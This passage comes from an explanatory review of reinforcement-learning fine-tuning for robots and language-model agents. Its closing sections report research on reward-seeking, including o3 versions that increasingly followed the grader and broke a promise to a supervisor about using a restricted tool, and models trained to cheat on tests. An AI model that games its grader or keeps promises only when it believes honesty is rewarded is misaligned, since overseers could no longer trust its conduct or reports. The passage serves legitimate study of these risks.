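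On the robot sequence, kickstarting failed completely because it pushed the arm to copy the pretrained policy even on the new tasks, which that policy had never learned. Behavioural cloning preserved the pretrained behaviour only on the familiar tasks, and the arm completed the whole sequence 80% of the time. Even 100 stored samples kept most of the benefit.

The strength of the penalty involves another trade-off. If the two policies swap places in the KL term, the best new policy has a simple form:

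π_new(a) ∝ π_pre(a) × exp(A(a) / β)

Here A(a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than the pretrained policy's average result, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained policy chooses the better of two actions 20% of the time, and that action is worth 2 points more than the other. The new policy chooses it 23% of the time with β = 10, 65% with β = 1, and 93% with β = 0.5.

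A strong penalty therefore prevents the policy from learning much of what it could from the reward. If the penalty is weak, errors in the estimated advantages can quickly make the policy worse, and these errors tend to be largest early in training. At any strength, an action that the pretrained policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, so this form of the penalty cannot produce entirely new behaviour. In NetHack, the team gradually reduced the kickstarting penalty during training, which protected the policy at first and gave it more freedom later.

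Training without reward can also cause forgetting. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) explains that imitation training on robot recordings can overwrite what a vision-language model learned from the web. Freezing the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers during this stage improved performance by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, after later fine-tuning.

### Five thousand steps of warm-up

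Unlike the NetHack player, policies pretrained by offline reinforcement learning come with a value function, which can itself cause the collapse. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such a policy starts training online without the data it was pretrained on. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard methods fell to nearly zero and did not recover.

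Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next action

Suppose the robot makes a harmless but slightly unfamiliar movement, and the true value of what follows is 10. Offline training has given unfamiliar actions low values, so the Q-function may estimate only 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous action is then 1.8 instead of 9. The error spreads back through the task in the same way, from each action to the one before it. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost its good behaviour.

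Mixing the old recordings into every update prevents the spiral, but it slows later learning and takes a lot of compute when the dataset is large. Zhou and colleagues instead let the pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps before changing any weights. They then fine-tune on these steps and the policy's later experience, using an ordinary online algorithm without the pessimism of offline training. The frozen policy mostly stays close to the behaviour in its recordings, where its value estimates are less pessimistic, so the early targets are more accurate and the Q-function can adjust to new experience without collapsing.

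Warm-up steps from a policy taking random actions barely helped, and steps from the original recordings helped less than an equal number of fresh steps. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes left training unstable, while 20,000 steps slowed learning on one of the three tasks tested.

Even with a warm-up, performance dipped at first, but it recovered quickly. Keeping the policy frozen for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the Q-function adjusted did not prevent the dip. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method can always avoid a dip, because on some tasks a tiny change in an action turns success into failure.

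The team also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a method that starts from random weights but can use the same recordings during practice, succeeded in none of 20 attempts after 50 minutes. This is good evidence for starting from a pretrained policy. However, pretraining and fine-tuning used the same task, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new one.

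A pretrained Q-function sped up learning in simulated mazes, where the recordings covered many routes, but added little in some other domains. Differences in how broad the recordings were might also explain why *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* found no benefit on its six manipulation tasks.

Warm-up data is not always enough. Sikchi and colleagues used it in some of their attempts to fine-tune all the weights of behavioural foundation models. These attempts still did worse than prompt search, though most of them had no pretrained value function for the warm-up to protect.

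### How π\*0.6 practises

For π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence turned reinforcement learning into something much closer to imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called Recap, which works as follows:

1. The policy and a separate value function train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
2. The policy learns the target task by imitating demonstrations of it.
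3. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes control to correct mistakes.
4. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
5. The policy trains on the same data, with a label on each action showing whether it turned out better than expected. The robot then practises again with the new policy.

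In each round, both networks restart from their pretrained weights instead of those from the previous round, which the team found helps prevent drift. The demonstrations also remain in the data, so Recap keeps training on the whole task, including stages the robot seldom reaches. This probably prevents much of the forgetting seen in NetHack.

An expert's corrections can show the robot how to recover from a bad grasp, but cannot easily make its movements slightly faster or smoother. Taking over is also disruptive, and even experts don't always do it well. The robot therefore learns these finer details through practice, using the reward.

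The reward is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for a success or a large negative number for a failure. At any point in a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this number from the camera images and the instruction, so it can estimate progress long before the attempt ends.

The advantage of an action compares the progress over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

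advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts that it needs another 300 steps. Fifty steps later, the prediction is 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. Now suppose the robot had picked up the coffee holder at a bad angle, and the prediction had risen to 320. The advantage would be −50 − 320 + 300 = −70. The value function can therefore attribute the failure to the bad grasp, even though the failure may only become obvious later, when the holder doesn't fit into the machine.

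### Asking for better than expected

Recap adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy learns by imitation from all the data, good and bad, and when it controls the robot, its input always contains the positive label. PPO would instead use the advantages to make some actions more likely and others less likely. This is awkward for a policy that produces movements by flow matching, because its probability for a given movement is hard to calculate.

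Suppose the robot grasps a cup from the side in 70% of the recordings and from above in 30%. Grasps from above turn out better than expected 80% of the time, and grasps from the side only 20% of the time. Positive grasps from above then make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of all grasps, and positive grasps from the side make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A policy given the positive label therefore grasps from above 24 / (24 + 14) = 63% of the time. Another round of practice could raise this further, though the value function would by then predict better results.

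The Multi-Game Decision Transformer does something similar with the return of the whole remaining game, whereas Recap's label covers a much shorter stretch of behaviour. Recap's policy still mostly chooses among actions that already appear in the data, so it tends to stay close to earlier behaviour even without a KL penalty.

This also limits exploration. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot finds new solutions only through the randomness in its policy and human help. The pretrained policy has to succeed occasionally before reward can improve it much, as with the car in Kinetix's Car-Ramp level.

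### Throughput and failures

The researchers measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final policy with the one trained only on demonstrations of the task, before any practice.

| Task | Throughput after practice | Failures after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding varied laundry (measured on button-up shirts) | More than doubled | About halved |
| Making a double espresso | More than doubled | About halved |
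| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Rose by 50% over two rounds | Fell to under 10% in the first round |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking boxes | Doubled after two rounds | Fell in both rounds |

Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Physical Intelligence also reports on its web page that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. That would mean failures fell from over half of attempts to under a tenth, a much larger reduction than the paper's figure of about half. The paper's figure is safer to rely on.

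Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Each round used 600 attempts without intervention and 360 with it. The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections, using 300 attempts per round on four robots, so reward alone can be enough when the starting policy is good.

A narrower experiment tested whether practice could remove one recurring error. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

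Amin and colleagues also compared Recap with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. Both did much worse than Recap on the T-shirt task and struggled to improve on the policy trained from demonstrations. However, all three methods learned from data collected while running Recap. PPO normally needs fresh data from its own current policy, so the comparison does not show how well PPO would do with data it collected itself.

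In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. This is much closer to useful work than a short trial, but people still had to mark the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene during training. That labour is easier to justify if one network can reuse the results, as π0.7 did when it learned to imitate several of these specialist policies.

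### Better at known tasks, or at new ones?

The team tested each π\*0.6 specialist on the task it had practised, so these results show that reward can make a familiar skill faster and more reliable, but not that it widens generalisation. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, but without a similar trial of the policy before practice, it is unclear how much reward contributed.

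Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation more directly in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, using a vision-language-action model on simulated pick-and-place tasks. They compared fine-tuning by PPO with imitation, varying different parts of the test separately. PPO gave better results with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and when objects or the robot started in new positions. The two methods did about equally well with unfamiliar backgrounds and visual disturbances.

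This pattern makes sense because a robot that practises will miss some grasps and have to recover, so it encounters positions that clean demonstrations leave out. Practising in front of the same background teaches it little about others. SIMA 2's practice in generated cities seems to have helped it in natural landscapes, but that practice covered many different scenes.

Evidence about new tasks is much weaker. The Zioneer Robot Team (2026), in *Z-1*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, first by imitation on 1,199 demonstrations and then with reward. The second stage raised the average success rate from 67.4% to 80.6%. The method, GRPO, needs no value function because it compares a group of attempts at the same task:

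advantage = (return − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from them. To make the comparison fairer, the team often copied the simulator's state partway through an attempt, so that several attempts shared the same approach to an object and differed only in how they handled it. Copying the state is easy in simulation but hardly possible with a real kitchen.

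*Z-1* uses no KL penalty, although GRPO limits the size of each update. Its success is compatible with the NetHack result, because the demonstrations covered the same tasks as the reinforcement learning and the policy already succeeded fairly often. The team chose the training settings separately for each task and tested the policy on the same 24 tasks it was trained on. The gain of 13 percentage points is therefore good evidence that training with reward improves performance on known tasks, but it provides no evidence about new ones.

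After training with reward, SimpleVLA-RL was nearly perfect on LIBERO but almost never succeeded at the new kinds of task in Xiao and colleagues' test. OpenVLA-OFT, a closely related model trained by imitation, did only slightly better on those tasks, so the result doesn't show that reward made generalisation worse. A clearer test would train one policy with reward on many tasks and compare its performance on other tasks before and after that training.

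## Language-model agents trained in many environments

When researchers fine-tuned policies with reward in NetHack and on robots, they tested most of them on the same tasks used for fine-tuning. Language-model agents make it easier to test whether such fine-tuning helps on new tasks. Text can describe a web shop, a household or a search engine, so a model can train in one environment and move to another without new input or output layers.

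### Text as action

A language model becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes. The model receives an instruction, writes some reasoning and ends with a command, such as a search query or a click on a product. The software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends or the model runs out of turns. Tool calls work the same way, with the command written in a form that another program can execute. The language model is the policy, the text of each turn is an action, and the observation is everything in the input so far.

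A grader then scores the attempt. It might run tests on a piece of code, compare a purchase with the customer's request, or ask another language model for a judgement. Training changes the weights in proportion to

return × Σₜ gradient of log P(action t | instruction, history before t)

Training on a successful attempt therefore makes all its actions more likely, including the useless ones. If an agent buys the right lamp after a pointless search, the search gets as much credit as the purchase. Over many attempts, pointless searches should also appear in failures, especially when the agent runs out of turns, so their credit tends to average out. GRPO, the algorithm used in *Z-1*, reduces the noise further by comparing each attempt with others at the same task.

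Each training environment can have its own commands and grader, but every update changes the same weights, so what the model learns in one environment can transfer to the others or interfere with them.

### What counts as a new environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, separate new tasks within a familiar environment from new environments, which differ in the background knowledge they require, in what the agent observes and in the commands it can use. Their study covers five environments:

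- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent looks for a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items
- ALFWorld, a simulated household with chores to complete
- BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows simple instructions

WebShop and BabyAI give graded rewards, while the other three only distinguish success from failure. BabyAI is also the only one that lists the available actions at every step.

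These environments are new only to the reinforcement learning stage. That stage started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which were released in 2024, after all five environments. The models' pretraining text may well have included Minecraft recipes, shopping pages and even descriptions of the benchmarks. SIMA 2's test in Minecraft had the same weakness.

### New tasks in a familiar environment

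Xi and colleagues first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. They trained with GRPO, using eight attempts per task, and also averaged test scores over eight attempts.

Training on easy tasks helped greatly with hard ones. In WebShop, training only on easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. The 3B model also became more efficient after training on BabyAI's easy tasks, needing an average of 4.2 turns instead of 10.8 and writing about a quarter as much text.

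Scores on SearchQA improved much less. Even after training on all its tasks, the 7B model scored only 26.6 on the hard questions. Training can teach an agent to search better, but many of these questions may also require knowledge or reading ability that a model this small lacks.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones usually gave the best result, though often by a small margin. For the 3B model in BabyAI, this order scored 89.3, compared with 88.6 for hard tasks first and 86.6 for a random mixture of the same tasks. In this case, most of the gain over the mixture came from training in two stages, regardless of their order.

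### Trained in one environment, tested in four others

The team then trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table shows the 7B results, with the score in the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
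| WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** | −3.23 |

On average, the 7B models gained about 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.44 points in other environments. The 3B models gained about 51 and 3.32 points. For both sizes, transfer to new environments was less than a tenth of the gain in the training environment, and it was only slightly larger for the 7B models.

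Individual results vary widely around these averages. Across both model sizes, scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of a training environment and a different test environment. Training the 7B model on any one of the other environments raised its BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. SearchQA scores barely improved with training on any other environment, and ALFWorld scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent little help in correcting itself.

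The largest gain, 18.48 points, came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. The untrained agent typed the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, then struggled to find the relevant details on the page. After practising with SearchQA's search engine, the agent searched for the key details and chose the right product. Not every environment that required repeated attempts taught this skill. On a SearchQA question, the agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly identical searches, got the same answers and eventually failed.

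An analysis of failures in WebShop also found that errors in which the agent lost track of what it had seen or done made up 21.9% of failures for agents trained elsewhere, compared with 4.3% for agents trained in WebShop. GPT-5-mini, another language model, categorised the failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Why BabyAI did harm

Training in BabyAI lowered the 7B model's average score in the other environments by 3.23 points because its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Excluding WebShop, the average rose by 1.8 points.

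Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's lists of available actions. In their account, the agent comes to depend on these lists during training and then fails to produce valid commands in environments without them. This plausibly explains the failures they examined, but it doesn't fit the 3B model's results well. After the same training, that model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. If dependence on the lists were the full explanation, the smaller model should have done worse in WebShop too. However, the comparison gives only one figure for each model and environment, and results may vary considerably between training runs.

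Even with this doubt, anyone fine-tuning an agent should retest it on each kind of task separately, because its average score can barely change while its score in one environment falls by nearly two-thirds.

### Several environments, in sequence or together

Some of the harm persisted when the agent trained in two environments. The 7B model scored 38.30 in WebShop after training in TextCraft, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

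In other cases, a second environment helped. Training in WebShop alone raised the 7B model's TextCraft score by 7 points. When training continued in SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI, the gain was between 10 and 16 points. This is some evidence that variety helps, although the agents trained in two environments also had more training in total.

The order of training environments could greatly affect scores in environments that the agent had not trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.63 points higher than the reverse order, and an ALFWorld score 10 points higher. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step towards SearchQA's stricter rules. Training in SearchQA alone had prepared the agent less well for both TextCraft and ALFWorld than training in BabyAI alone, so the effect of the last environment did not simply override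 that of the first.

The agents forgot surprisingly little. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Plain fine-tuning, by contrast, had badly damaged the NetHack agent's performance. One difference is that NetHack's early and deeper levels look alike, whereas a language model's input shows clearly whether it is in a shop or a crafting game, so improving in one need not change what it does in the other.

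Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. The two approaches reached similar performance, although forgetting was more noticeable on ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. Both approaches can produce one agent that handles all five environments, but they leave no unseen environment for testing transfer.

Five environments is also very few. CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels to generalise well, and if language-model agents need anything like that variety in environments, we should expect weak transfer from five.

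### A longer training sequence

Amazon used a similar sequence on a much larger model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started from an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. The team first trained it to imitate 9 million examples, 46% of which showed agents using tools or writing software. Seven further stages then trained the model on reasoning, coding, following instructions, general tool use, software engineering, web search and, finally, open-ended answers.

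For most stages, the team removed tasks that the model always or never solved, much as Kinetix selects levels by learnability. They ordered the stages largely by how easily the model could game the grader. Tests that run a program are hard to pass without solving the problem, so reasoning and coding came early. A language model judging open-ended answers is easier to fool, so that stage came last to limit the harm from gaming.

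| Test | Before the stage aimed at it | Straight after that stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Using a range of tools (MCP-Atlas) | 35.0 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Following instructions over a conversation (Multi-challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 |

Later stages generally preserved earlier gains, as Xi and colleagues also found in small models. Only the modest improvement in software engineering disappeared. The score for following instructions over a conversation rose another 10 points during four stages that did not target it, so there was also some positive transfer.

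Chang and colleagues conclude that imitation builds a broad set of abilities and that reward mostly refines them. Imitation and reward play the same roles in π\*0.6. The results in the table show that one network can accumulate many skills from staged training. However, each stage trained the kind of skill that the test measures, so the results do not show how the network would perform in an environment unlike any of the stages.

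### Unfamiliar games and a simulated humanoid

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that. It is a set of interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading language models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In eight months, language models went from failing almost all of a test designed to be unfamiliar to solving most of it. A model that works out a game's rules during play is adapting in context, as AdA did in XLand, but these games do not come from a generator that the model is known to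 have trained on.

ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup includes the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. The model can therefore solve all the games when this software suits it, but its 70.3% is a better guide to how well it would do in a new environment for which nobody had adapted the software. The 100% is also not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Claude Fable 5.2, whose 79% comes from the standard setup. The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results shows how much the interface matters, as it did for the small agent that moved from BabyAI to WebShop.

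We also can't determine from these scores how much training in many environments contributed. The March and November models differ in many ways, and once the benchmark was public, developers could have trained on similar games. Xi and colleagues used much weaker models, but their experiments isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which a comparison of finished products cannot do.

General-purpose language models can also control a simulated humanoid. Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks and reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, although it was not built as a robot policy. This fits Playground's finding that general-purpose models now lead its index of robot benchmarks. With 100 episodes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and ten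 simulated tasks are a narrow basis for predicting how such a model would control a physical robot.

### A goal that works in every environment

Training in varied environments can correct a wrong goal if that goal and the right one call for different behaviour in some of them, as they did in the CoinRun levels with a moved coin. Language-model agents could learn the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards. Varying the environments would not expose this goal, because every training environment has a grader, and an agent that works out what each grader rewards will score well in all of them.

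Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model may earn a high reward without being reward-seeking, for example if it writes correct code because the user asked for it and doesn't consider the grader.

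As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically. Choosing training tasks by regret, which helped in the cheese mazes, would not distinguish them either. A reward-seeker that correctly judges what its grader rewards gets the best possible return on every task, so its regret is always zero.

### The prediction about varied training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any tendency that appears in some of a model's attempts but not others, such as apologising, checking an answer or reasoning about the grader.

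The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, expresses a similar idea. If training gives each attempt weight in proportion to its reward, then

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward + transmission

The first term is selection. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.42, and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.018. Selection therefore raises the trait's share by 0.018 / 0.42, or about 4 percentage points, to 14%. The transmission term covers changes in the trait that do not come from selection, such as when the same text begins to produce different activity inside the network.

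The equation uses the correlation between a trait and success, so a trait that tends to appear in successful attempts can spread even if it doesn't cause the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features of a model's internal activity during GRPO training on school mathematics problems. The researchers held the features' scores fixed, which removed the transmission term, and trained the model for 20 steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, though the size and course of the change differed between features. This supports the equation as an account of short-term changes, but training on a single set of mathematics problems can't show the effect of varied training environments.

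If total compute stays the same, van der Weij and colleagues expect more varied training to favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose an agent can succeed with either of two strategies. One is a habit that works in only one environment, where its initial odds are 1 to 100. The other is to work out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment but has initial odds of 1 to 10,000. Each round of practice multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.1 if it works in that round's environment.

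| Training | Odds of a local habit | Odds of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds in one environment | 138 | 1.4 |
| 10 rounds in each of ten environments | 0.026 | 1.4 |

Both rows use the same compute. With one environment, the local habit benefits from all 100 rounds and stays a hundred times as common as reasoning about the grader. With ten, each local habit benefits from only 10 rounds, while reasoning about the grader benefits from all 100 and becomes far more common than any local habit.

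The example assumes that what an agent learns about graders in one environment carries over fully to the next. Xi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, at least for small models, because most of what their agents learned stayed in the training environment. The same argument applies to strategies that developers would welcome, such as reading the instructions carefully or trying to do what the user wants. Training in varied environments favours general strategies over local ones, but it does not by itself determine which general strategy an agent learns.

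*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a different toy model. In that model, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. When initial probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for real training.

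### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, studied a real model, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Asking these versions about their motives would have been unreliable, as would stating a grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. When one prompt made a model choose between a grader and a user, it reasoned that it should choose the user because graders would reward that choice.

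The team therefore changed what the models believed. They wrote synthetic articles and papers that treated an invented fact as true, then fine-tuned two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

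grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would produce a negative gap. The users' opposing preference is essential because otherwise the model might use comprehensions because it had read so much about them, or because it assumed that users liked them too.

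Later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did across 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

The same method had a larger effect on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete the task only with that tool. The figures are the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

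| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. When it believed that the grader rewarded completion, it broke its promise about as often as it did without the synthetic documents. The gain in honesty might therefore disappear when no grader is present, or when the model believes there is none.

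Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained another version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

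The o3 experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because the versions differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, and the team did not compare training on few environments with training on many at equal compute. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies extend this kind of training, because they think tracking the grader works in many environments, but they did not test this explanation.

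The trend may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not overturn the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently and Olmo 3 may be less capable of reasoning about a grader. Because Olmo's training is documented and vigji released the code and data, other researchers can now vary the training itself, which they can't do with o3.
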